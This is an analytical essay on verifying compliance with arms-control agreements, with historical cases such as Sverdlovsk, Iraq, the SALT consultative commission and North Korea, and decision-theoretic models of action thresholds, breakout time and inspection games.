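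Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who would later help explain yellow rain, was more doubtful. The CIA asked him to review its evidence, much of which was second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. He questioned how reliable those sources were, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk told him he had noticed nothing unusual. Wampler and Blanton think that the agencies' mistake over yellow rain, which was bee droppings, probably strengthened his doubts. It was reasonable to trust the agencies less after that, but their mistake was not evidence about what had happened in Sverdlovsk.

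In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The account had some strengths, since anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before the revolution of 1917, and veterinarians had reportedly seen animals die before doctors saw people die.

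The contaminated-meat explanation fitted other facts less well. Most of the victims were men, which is strange if whole families were eating the same meat. Soviet officials answered that the head of the household received the largest portion, and that heavy drinking had given many men ulcers or gastritis, which made them more susceptible. Both claims are possible, but neither follows from the idea that the meat was contaminated. The CIA dismissed both as fabrications.

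The two explanations made different predictions about where the victims had been. People infected by meat should have been spread out according to where they bought or ate it, while people infected by airborne spores should have been downwind of the source on the same day. For years nobody outside the Soviet Union could check, because the city was closed to foreigners and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

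Meselson kept asking to visit, and after the Soviet Union collapsed he took a team there in 1992 and 1993. The team used a list of the dead, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families to work out where people had been in the first week of April 1979. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that of the 66 patients whose home and workplace the team knew, 57 had probably spent their days in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others had lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

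Five men had neither lived nor worked in that part of the city, but had attended military reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April at the army base next to Compound 19. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, and not again before the first recorded illness two days later. Less than 2% of the readings for the rest of April showed a wind from that direction. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.

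Russian pathologists had also kept autopsy material, which showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. It also became doubtful that animals had started dying before people fell ill, because the earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax were on 5 April, a day after the first human case.

The study corrected the intelligence agencies on one point. They had assumed that inhaled anthrax develops within days, so they used contaminated meat to explain the deaths that came weeks later. Meselson and colleagues found that a single release could account for the whole outbreak, with incubation periods of up to 43 days, but they could not explain why nobody under 24 had caught inhalation anthrax.

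The amount of anthrax that escaped remains disputed. The study's estimate ranges from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, an amount that could be consistent with defensive research. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kg. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. President Boris Yeltsin had already conceded in 1992 that military work caused the outbreak.

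Meselson was wrong about the meat for several years, but he and his colleagues had said what further evidence they needed, and they changed their minds when they obtained it. Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior Russian general, was still rejecting their new conclusion in 1998. He argued in part that nobody on the military base at Compound 19 had fallen ill, but the Russian government's own list of the dead included five people who lived there.

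### Iraq, before and after 1991

Analysts were at first not suspicious enough about Iraq and later far too suspicious. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared and found it in order, but they had little opportunity to look elsewhere. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods, including electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive it. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

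That discovery gave analysts good reason to raise the base rate for Iraqi cheating. They had reason to raise it again in 1995, when Iraq admitted to much more work on biological weapons than it had previously declared. By October 2002, American intelligence agencies were telling Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, an American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had probably destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year. Iraq had destroyed many of these weapons in secret and had few records to prove it.

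Before the war, many analysts treated the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. Suppose they thought there was an 80% chance that Iraq had hidden stocks and, if it did, a 60% chance that a round of inspections would miss them. One round that found nothing should have lowered the probability of hidden stocks to 71%, and five independent rounds should have lowered it to 24%. The rounds would not be fully independent if Iraq had one excellent hiding place, so the real drop might be smaller. An empty site could have raised the probability only if violators were more likely than innocent countries to have empty sites.

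The agencies also counted some evidence more than once. Their claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on the invented story of one defector, known as Curveball, which reached them in about a hundred separate reports. A presidential commission criticised both errors in 2005. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it had no mandate to examine how politicians used those conclusions.

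Koch and colleagues note that the heads of the two UN commissions responsible for chemical, biological and missile inspections stressed Iraq's failure to comply, while the head of the IAEA stressed its compliance. Koch and colleagues leave open whether this was because the IAEA was more lenient or because Iraq was more open about its nuclear work.

### What might prevent these mistakes

Analysts can write down what they expect to see under each explanation before they look. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify the most likely violations, and their own possible responses, before entering an agreement. In 1980, an analyst who suspected a leak in Sverdlovsk could have predicted that the victims had been in a line downwind of the compound. Diplomats would then have known to ask where the victims had been, which was the main missing fact, since the wind records were eventually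 available from an archive in Colorado.

The best evidence for writing down predictions comes from forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave numerical probabilities for political events, and researchers scored the forecasts for accuracy. Short training in probability and working in teams both improved the scores. But most of the questions were clearly settled within months, while the argument about Sverdlovsk lasted for more than a decade. Analysts who wait that long to learn whether they were right will not learn much from their scores.

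Another safeguard is a separate team that argues the opposite case. In 1976 the CIA invited outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. Most of them already believed the CIA was too optimistic. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new kind of submarine detector, and suggested that it might have deployed one that nobody had noticed. Many of the team's other warnings also turned out to be exaggerated. A team like this is more useful if its members don't all share the same suspicion and if someone tests its claims as strictly as the claims it challenges.

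Separating compliance analysts from the people who negotiated the agreement may also help, because the negotiators' reputations are tied to it. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, argues that the two groups should not work in the same government agency. Her example is New START, a US-Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons. In 2023 the State Department reported that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections, and said it could not certify Russian compliance. Yet the department's official in charge of arms control said she saw no evidence of noncompliance. Dodge considers this claim misleading, because the United States could no longer monitor what Russia was doing.

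The contradiction is real, but Dodge is a strong critic of arms control and does not compare agencies that separate the two jobs with agencies that don't. The intelligence agencies that were right about Compound 19 were also wrong about yellow rain, and they hadn't negotiated either treaty. Independent analysts also need someone to listen to them. In 2002, centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy argued that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were unsuited to enriching uranium and were probably for rockets. They were right, but most of the agencies overruled them.

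A running file of unresolved anomalies would at least put the three notes about the data centre in one place. But people can mistake an entry for proof, or waive it. UN inspectors kept such a file on Iraq, and one entry concerned about 6,500 chemical bombs that Iraq had apparently failed to account for. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, warned in February 2003 that nobody should conclude from a gap in the accounts that the weapons existed, but some governments did so anyway. NASA's engineers had formally listed the damaged booster seals as a reason not to launch, and managers waived the restriction before each flight. Whoever adds an entry should therefore write down what evidence would close it, and someone other than the manager responsible for the schedule should decide whether that evidence has arrived.

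## Deciding how much evidence is enough and how long to wait

Some entries in such a file will stay open for months or years. Meanwhile, the monitoring party has to decide whether the evidence it has is enough to act on.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of a violation, which the analysts have reached from the base rate and the evidence. Let F be the cost of taking a certain step against a compliant party (a false alarm), and M the cost of failing to take it against a violator (a missed violation). If the monitoring party acts, it expects to lose (1 − p) × F, because acting is a mistake only if the other party is compliant. If it holds back, it expects to lose p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

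p > F / (F + M)

Each step has its own F, the harm it would do if there were no violation, and its own M, the harm it would prevent if there were one. Asking a data centre's operator a question might have an F of 1 and an M of 9, which gives a threshold of 10%. Cutting off the operator's supply of chips might have an F of 3 and an M of only 1, because a violator may already have all the chips it needs, so the threshold is 75%. A severe step that would prevent little harm therefore needs very strong evidence, however dangerous the violation is.

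With a base rate of 2%, evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 to reach the 10% threshold and about 147 to reach the 75% threshold. The first signal in the earlier example of 1,000 sites had a ratio of 12, which is enough to justify asking a question. Adding the second, independent signal raises the ratio to 72 and the probability to about 60%, which is too low to justify cutting off the chips.

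*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) distinguishes ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the facts, from ambivalence, which is uncertainty about what to do. When the probability of a violation is 50%, the facts are as ambiguous as they can be, but a monitoring party whose threshold for acting is 10% should have no doubt about what to do. O'Neill also points out that a government that sees little value in a treaty and great danger in violations will accuse sooner than others.

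### Acting before breakout

Waiting usually improves the evidence, but it also uses up breakout time. To stop a violator in time, the monitoring party has to meet this condition:

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of the violation until someone notices it. Decision time includes any further tests and debate. Response time ends when the response takes effect, which may be long after a government announces it.

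Suppose a state could turn spent reactor fuel into metal for a bomb in 60 days, and inspectors visit the fuel store every 20 days. If the state removes fuel just after a visit, the inspectors will find the count short on day 20. If an effective response takes 25 days, the monitoring governments have to decide by day 35. That leaves 15 days to find out whether the fuel is missing or a clerk made a mistake.

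Now suppose the probability of a violation is 50%, F is 4 and M is 6. The threshold is 40%, so the governments would do better to act than to do nothing. But they can also wait for a recount that will settle the question in 10 days:

| Choice on day 20 | What can go wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | The state is innocent (50%), at a cost of 4 | 2 |
| Wait 10 days for the recount | The state is guilty (50%), and the delay adds a cost of 1 | 0.5 |
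| Wait 30 days for a full investigation | The state is guilty (50%), and the response comes too late, at a cost of 6 | 3 |

The recount is worth waiting for, but the full investigation isn't, even if it would be more thorough. Real tests are seldom conclusive, so waiting is less attractive in practice than in this example.

The 60 days are also only an estimate. If breakout takes 40 days, the governments have to decide by day 15, before the inspectors have noticed anything. Hurrying the decision cannot fix that, so the parties would need more frequent visits, a faster response agreed in advance, or a rule that keeps the material in a form that takes longer to use.

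### The IAEA's quantities and times

The International Atomic Energy Agency has set numbers for both questions, how much and how soon. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It also estimates conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components. The table's last column gives the agency's traditional goals for detecting the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

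| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as unirradiated compounds or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium); 20 tonnes of thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

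These goals do not meet the time condition in the worst case. A state could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb components about three weeks before the one-month detection deadline. With irradiated fuel, detection after three months would leave no time to decide or respond. The table slightly understates the time available, because the conversion times leave out transporting the material and assembling the bomb. They also assume the state has every plant it needs, has tested the process and has already made the other parts. Few states are that well prepared, but one resuming an old weapons programme might be.

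The goals are therefore better at making a potential violator expect to be caught than at ensuring that anyone can stop it in time. According to the glossary, the risk of early detection is expected to have a significant deterrent effect, although that effect cannot really be quantified.

Some critics want stricter thresholds. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting the significant quantities of the most dangerous materials by a factor of about eight, which would lower the threshold for plutonium to roughly 1 kg. Outsiders also find it hard to check the IAEA's performance. According to FDD (2017), an American think tank, the agency's guidelines still set minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, but its yearly report no longer shows whether inspectors meet them. Since 2014 the agency has designed new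 inspection plans for each state individually, and it keeps them internal.

### When the inspected party adapts

The base rate depends partly on the threshold, because a party thinking of resuming a banned activity will consider how likely it is to be caught. The threshold formula ignores this and treats the base rate as fixed. Game theorists call these situations inspection games and first studied them in the 1960s for arms control. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, surveys later uses in auditing and environmental monitoring.

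*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) divides inspected parties into those that always comply, those that always violate and those that can be deterred. For the first two types, a calculation with a fixed base rate works well, because nothing the monitoring party does will change their behaviour. If the party can probably be deterred, the threshold should make compliance more attractive than violation.

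For example, the data centre from the first section has a weekly suspicion score that averages 0 during permitted work and 2 during training. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 10 to the operator, complying without being accused is worth 6, and being accused while innocent is worth 0. Being caught is worth 2, since the operator keeps some of what it gained.

| Score that triggers an accusation | Value of complying | Value of violating |
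|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

A threshold of 2 is too lenient because half of all violations would go undetected. A threshold of −1 is too strict because the monitoring party would accuse a compliant operator 84% of the time, leaving the operator little reason to comply. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence, in addition to the harm they cause directly.

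The line that deters this operator with the fewest false alarms is just below 2. Weissenberger warns against setting it so close to the edge, because a small error could lead a complying operator to violate. The results also depend on what happens after a violator is caught. If being caught were worth 6 to the operator instead of 2, no line would deter it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, similarly argued that states have little reason to fear detection if they lose less from the consequences than they gain from the violation.

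With a 2% base rate, one week's score would have to reach about 3.5 before the probability of training passed the 75% threshold for a severe step. If the operator knew that scores below 3.5 had no consequences, violating would be worth about 9.5 to it and complying only 6, so the base rate would soon rise above 2%.

Better monitoring can have surprising effects. In the 1980s officials in the Reagan administration asked for verification that left as little ambiguity as possible. O'Neill gives an example in which a better test leaves more:

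| | Old test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Violators that the test flags | 30% | 76% |
| Compliant parties that it flags | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of cheating before the test | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a flag | 63% | 50% |

The better test deters most cheating, so a larger share of its flags are false alarms. The observer is less certain after a flag but much better off overall. In another of O'Neill's examples, a better test increases cheating from 12.5% to 14.3%, because the observer uses it to accuse more cautiously. He intends these numbers to illustrate the logic, not to predict what any government would do. Still, they show that analysts should assume a lower base rate of cheating after monitoring improves, provided the other side knows about the improvement.

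Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found that, paradoxically, states use verification technology less often when it is better. Suppose a violator gains 1 if it escapes and loses 4 if it is caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 20%. If an inspection finds only half of all violations, inspectors need to visit in 40% of months. If it finds all of them, 20% of months is enough. A fall in the number of inspections can therefore result from better technology rather than neglect.

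### Breaches just below the line

Most of these models allow only two choices, complying or violating. Real violators can also choose how much to violate, and if they know exactly what triggers a response, they can stay just below that threshold. They can also time a breach to follow a scheduled visit.

Random checks make it harder for a state to time a violation. In the spent-fuel example, a state that knows the inspectors come every 20 days can count on 20 days alone with the fuel. If the inspectors instead have a 1 in 20 chance of visiting on any given day, the average number of visits stays the same, but there is a 23% chance that they come within the first five days. However, there is also a 17% chance that they don't come for 35 days, by which time the governments should already have decided. Setting a maximum gap between random visits would keep them hard to predict without allowing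 such long delays.

A monitoring party can make part of its method public. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) considers an inspector who has a limited number of visits and publicly commits to a random schedule. The inspected party then complies as long as any visits remain. If the inspector uses the same schedule without committing to it, the inspected party sometimes cheats. Commitment matters because an inspector who believes that everyone is complying is tempted to save money by skipping visits, and the inspected party can foresee this. However, an inspected party that has seen the last visit of the year knows it will not be inspected again until January.

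Monitoring parties should instead count small breaches together. The IAEA glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, where a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, where it takes small amounts that add up to one. Suppose a plant's monthly plutonium accounts have a standard deviation of 2 kg, and inspectors raise an alarm whenever 4 kg or more seems to be missing. A thief who takes 2 kg a month will have 8 kg, a significant quantity, after four months.

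| Test over four months | Catches a theft of 2 kg a month | Wrongly accuses an honest plant |
|---|---|---|
| Four monthly tests, alarm at 4 kg | 50% | 9% |
| One test of the four-month total, alarm at 8 kg | 50% | 2% |

Adding up the monthly discrepancies catches a slow theft just as often as the monthly test, with about a quarter of the false alarms. But if all 8 kg were taken in the first month, inspectors would have to wait until the fourth month for an even chance of noticing. They can use both tests and raise the monthly alarm threshold to 5 kg. They would then catch the sudden theft in the same month 93% of the time and the slow one at least half the time, and wrongly accuse an honest plant less than 5% of the time. This works only if the monthly errors are independent. If the plant's scales always read slightly low, the error will add up along with any theft.

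The same approach can work for breaches that nobody can measure, such as late declarations or blocked cameras. For example, an agreement could entitle the monitoring party to a visit after three unexplained incidents in a year. The parties need to list in advance the kinds of incident that count, so that nobody can pick out oddities afterwards and count those too.

### The dispute over "militarily significant" violations

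Even when governments are certain of a breach, they also disagree about whether a small one deserves a response. According to O'Neill, the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations wanted verification that would allow a timely response to any "militarily significant" cheating. On this view, a few extra missiles do not matter if they leave the balance of power unchanged. But President Reagan told Congress in 1985 that his administration would accept only strict compliance with every provision.

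The argument continued over New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. During the Senate's hearings in 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates said Russia could not cheat in a militarily significant way. He based this partly on the inspections and partly on the ability of American nuclear forces to survive an attack and adapt. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded those forces, said any secret deployment would concern him because deliberate cheating was politically significant.

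In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. Dodge objects that, without inspections, the department could not know the number was small. She adds that the American forces Gates was counting on were behind schedule. Her first objection is a strong argument against calling any breach insignificant without measuring it, although the department may have learned more from satellites and other intelligence than it published. Her second shows that a breach can become more or less significant even if the violator does nothing more.

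Much of the dispute is about the size of M. Suppose that accusing an innocent party of a small breach does 3 units of harm, and that a real breach does only 1 unit of harm to the military balance. The threshold is then 75%. If the violator also concludes from being ignored that it can safely go further, and this later does 4 more units of harm, M rises to 5 and the threshold falls to 38%.

It is hard to show that tolerance has this effect. Russia blocked the inspections first and may have broken the warhead limit later, as Dodge's side would expect. But Russia was also at war in Ukraine, and the end of inspections would have made cheating easier whatever lesson Moscow had drawn from the American response. The Soviet leaders who built the radar near Krasnoyarsk expected a reaction they could tolerate, but that does not prove that an earlier unpunished breach led them to expect it.

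Strictness also has drawbacks. O'Neill notes that more sensitive monitoring finds smaller breaches, so a government that used to argue about the number of missiles starts arguing about their details. If it treats each small breach as a crisis, it will have many crises over the least important parts of the treaty. Opponents of arms control can also demand perfect compliance and certain verification to block worthwhile agreements.

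The IAEA's practice suggests a partial compromise. It uses the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium, to plan its inspections, but a state that diverts 7 kg has still broken its promise. A monitoring party can similarly focus its inspectors on the most serious breaches and still ask about small ones, since asking requires little evidence. The two sides would still disagree about how to respond when the answer confirms a small breach.

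## Asking for clarification, inspecting and halting the activity meanwhile

A monitoring party usually asks its first question about a suspicious fact in private, so that it can drop the matter without embarrassment if it has misread the evidence. But asking also shows the other side what the monitoring party has seen. If Washington asks about one missile silo out of a hundred, Moscow learns that American satellites can photograph that silo, and may guess that they missed another.

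### Private questions in the Standing Consultative Commission

In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to handle such questions under the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, together known as SALT I. Diplomats, officers and intelligence experts from both countries met in Geneva at least twice a year. Neither side's commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

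Two of the American commissioners, Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, described the SCC's work at a secret hearing, which was later declassified as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The president decided which questions to raise, after intelligence analysts and an interagency group had reviewed the evidence. By 1979 the United States had raised eight. These are five of them:

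| What American intelligence noticed | Soviet reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| New silos of an unfamiliar design (1973), although the Interim Agreement banned new launchers for intercontinental missiles | They were launch-control facilities | The United States gathered more intelligence, agreed, and closed the matter in early 1977 |
| An air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles (1973–74), possibly a step towards an illegal missile defence | No air-defence radar had taken part in such tests, and the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety | The activity stopped a short time later |
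| A new missile-defence radar in Kamchatka (1975), outside the test ranges that the United States had listed | Kamchatka was already a test range in 1972 | Both sides accepted Kamchatka as a test range and clarified the rules for new ones |
| Old missile launchers still not fully dismantled after the deadline (1976) | 41 were unfinished | The Soviet Union finished the work by a new deadline |
| A large net over a silo at a test range (1977) | The Interim Agreement did not apply | The Soviet Union removed the net anyway |

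The Soviet Union also questioned the shelters, each about 2,700 square feet, that American crews were putting over missile silos. The United States said the shelters protected the crews' work from the weather, but the Soviet Union said they hid the silos from its satellites. The United States made them almost 50% smaller, and the Soviet Union complained that they were still too big.

The SCC was better at getting the two sides to change their behavior than at establishing what they had done. The end of the Soviet radar tests didn't show whether they had been illegal, because the Soviets could have stopped either after finishing an illegal test or just to reassure the Americans. Washington accepted the explanation for the new silos only after its own intelligence supported it, more than three years after the silos had first appeared. Because the SCC had two regular sessions a year, a party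 that wanted time could keep promising a fuller answer at the next one.

Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence had stopped the United States from raising a question. He worried more about telemetry, because complaining that the Soviet Union had encrypted a signal needed for verification might require American officials to reveal which signals they could read. He thought Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating. Still, he wanted the United States to ask questions as soon as it had established the facts, because delay would add to suspicion and might encourage the Soviet Union to test American resolve.

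Critics thought the SCC hid violations. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, an article from the Carter years, argued that the Soviet record looked clean only because Washington had never charged a violation. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the SCC "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". President Reagan later complained in the US State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that extensive exchanges had brought neither corrections nor adequate explanations.

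*Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times opinion piece by a former arms control official, blamed the Reagan administration instead, saying that Weinberger had ordered the American commissioner to accuse the Soviet Union and forbidden him to explore the facts. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, agrees that the administration heavily downplayed the SCC in its first term and that public allegations made useful talks harder. But the channel had not closed completely. The *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), an internal American paper, shows officials still working out how to approach several weapons disputes at the October session.

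A record without charges is weak evidence of compliance, as the critics said, but *Technology and politics* points out that the SCC was never meant to prosecute anyone. Its members were supposed to assume that both governments wanted to keep the agreement, and to solve problems on that basis. This worked for late dismantling and badly placed nets, which were easy to correct, but not for the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet Union did not admit was a violation until 1989.

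The SCC also could not fill a gap in the treaty. The Interim Agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides had never agreed on what counted as heavy. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missiles it replaced, American officials objected but could not call it a violation. The SALT II negotiators eventually defined the term.

### Formal requests and closer routine monitoring

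A formal clarification request makes stalling easier to see because the answer has a deadline. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives the state receiving the request 10 days to respond. The state must provide enough information to answer the concern and explain how that information resolves it.

The asking state can also go through the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The council has a day to forward the question, the other state has 10 days to answer, and the council has another day to pass the answer back, for a total of at most 12 days. If the asking state is dissatisfied, it can request a second round, in which the council may call on a group of experts. After that, it can request a special session of the council. The second round has no deadline of its own, but if the doubt remains 60 days after the first request,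 the asking state may seek a special session of all the member states.

The council tells every member state about each request, so the matter is no longer private. The inspected party also learns how seriously others take the evidence.

A deadline can force a state to reply, but it can't ensure that the reply is useful. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within days, largely by putting its own questions to Germany, France, Sweden and Britain, and the 45 states said it had not answered theirs. Their request did at least show that Russia could not, or would not, give a convincing explanation.

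The monitoring party can meanwhile monitor sites it already has access to more closely, for example by visiting more often or taking more samples. *Technology and politics* notes that states accept routine inspections more readily than special ones, since routine inspections involve no accusation and keep foreigners to a few known places. Routine inspections also reveal less about what the monitoring party suspects, unless all the extra visits are to one building.

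Routine visits cannot establish what is happening at an undeclared site, as Iraq showed before 1991. A state can also stall by cooperating readily at its declared sites, which keeps inspectors busy and improves its reputation. Sometimes, though, a measurement at a declared site shows that something is missing elsewhere.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste at the Yongbyon nuclear centre and wiped surfaces in the plant to collect tiny particles.

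The particles showed when the plutonium had been separated from used fuel. Fresh plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. About 4.7% of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium one year after separation, and about 13.5% after three years. If all the plutonium came from one operation, all the samples should show the same age.

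The samples did not match the declaration. They pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The composition of the waste also did not match that of the declared plutonium, so there was probably more plutonium and more waste somewhere. The inspectors could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

American satellite images showed two sites near Yongbyon that looked like disguised waste stores. Samples from them might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the head of the IAEA, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, the agency's term for access beyond its routine visits. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. It also objected to the agency's use of American intelligence.

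The IAEA's board looked at the satellite images and gave North Korea a month to allow the checks it had agreed to. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. The board found that because North Korea had not allowed the checks, the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. It did not claim that North Korea had built a bomb.

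This finding was much easier to defend than a claim about the missing plutonium, because nobody disputed that North Korea had refused inspectors access. It also meant that North Korea could not succeed simply by keeping them out. But it did not establish how much plutonium there was, which American estimates put at up to enough for one or two bombs.

The request also forced the United States to show its satellite images to governments that included North Korea's friends, and brought it close to war with North Korea in 1994. That October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for oil and the promise of two power reactors. The agreement put off the question of past plutonium production until much of the work on the new reactors was complete. The framework collapsed before then, and the IAEA never carried out the special inspection.

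### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, a few weeks before Blix's request. The convention gives an accused state less room to block an inspection. Any member state can ask for a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory, and if its suspicions are urgent, it doesn't have to finish the clarification process first. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, called this the convention's most significant feature.

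The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's director-general, with the information behind its concern. The director-general must notify the inspected state at least 12 hours before the inspection team arrives in the country. The council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The requesting and inspected states cannot take part in the decision.

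Blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of the 41 members, or at least 31 votes. A member that abstains, perhaps to avoid offending either side, in effect helps the inspection go ahead. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite rule, under which at least 30 of its council's 51 members would have to approve an inspection. An abstention would then help the accused state, which could avoid inspection if only 22 members withheld their votes.

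The 12 hours' notice covers only the team's arrival at an airport or other point of entry. Under the convention's detailed rules, the inspected state then has up to 36 hours from arrival to bring the team to the edge of the site, and up to 108 hours from arrival to let it inside. A state that uses all its time can therefore keep inspectors out until five days after the notice. Inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time, which makes it harder to drive evidence away. Five days may be enough to clean a small laboratory, but probably not to remove every trace of a large production plant.

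The inspected state must provide access, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. This is called managed access. Its staff may remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. They may also limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present, or ask inspectors to enter only a limited number of buildings, which the inspectors choose at random.

Suppose inspectors may enter 10 of a site's 50 buildings. If only one building contains evidence, they have a 20% chance of choosing it. If five buildings do, the chance of entering at least one of them rises to 69%. Managed access is therefore better at finding a large operation than a small one.

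The inspectors' final report must cover the facts they found and how well the inspected state cooperated. The requesting state can ask to send an observer, and if the inspected state refuses, the report must record the refusal. The council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

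No government was known to have requested a challenge inspection by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. States have had plenty of suspicions, but requesting an inspection has drawbacks. The requesting state must reveal some of its evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state moved the incriminating material in time, the accused can claim innocence. It can also respond by requesting an inspection of one of the other state's sensitive military bases. And the first request will seem more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

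Governments have also found less confrontational ways to investigate. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain invited OPCW experts to collect samples, so they did not need access to Russia. In Syria, the OPCW's director-general set up a fact-finding mission. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that the mission had no mandate to say who was responsible, whereas an investigation under Article IX could examine whether a member state had used chemical weapons. In 2018, after years of attacks, the OPCW created a separate team to identify those responsible.

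*Technology and politics* wrongly predicted in 1985 that there was virtually no prospect of states accepting challenge inspections in the foreseeable future. Its argument that these inspections depend on trust was more accurate, since each state has to believe that others will not abuse them. The procedure has not been used, but it may still deter some violators, though nobody can measure how many.

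### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

The United States had no right to a challenge inspection in North Korea when it found a large underground site at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Yongbyon. In August 1998, American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a reactor or a plutonium plant there, either of which would have violated the Agreed Framework.

North Korea denied the accusation and at first demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999, after months of talks, it agreed to let American specialists visit more than once. The United States promised 100,000 tonnes of food and help with growing potatoes, though American officials denied that this was a payment for access.

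The specialists spent several days at the site in May 1999 and found a large complex of empty, unfinished tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, and that the tunnels were the wrong size and layout for the kind of reactor it had suspected. With major changes, the tunnels might have been able to hold a plutonium plant. A second visit in May 2000 found no sign of further work.

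The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri were weak evidence, because North Korea had had nine months to clear them. Their shape was better evidence, because North Korea could not easily have made a reactor hall smaller. The visits therefore settled the main question about the site, although they did not show what the tunnels were for.

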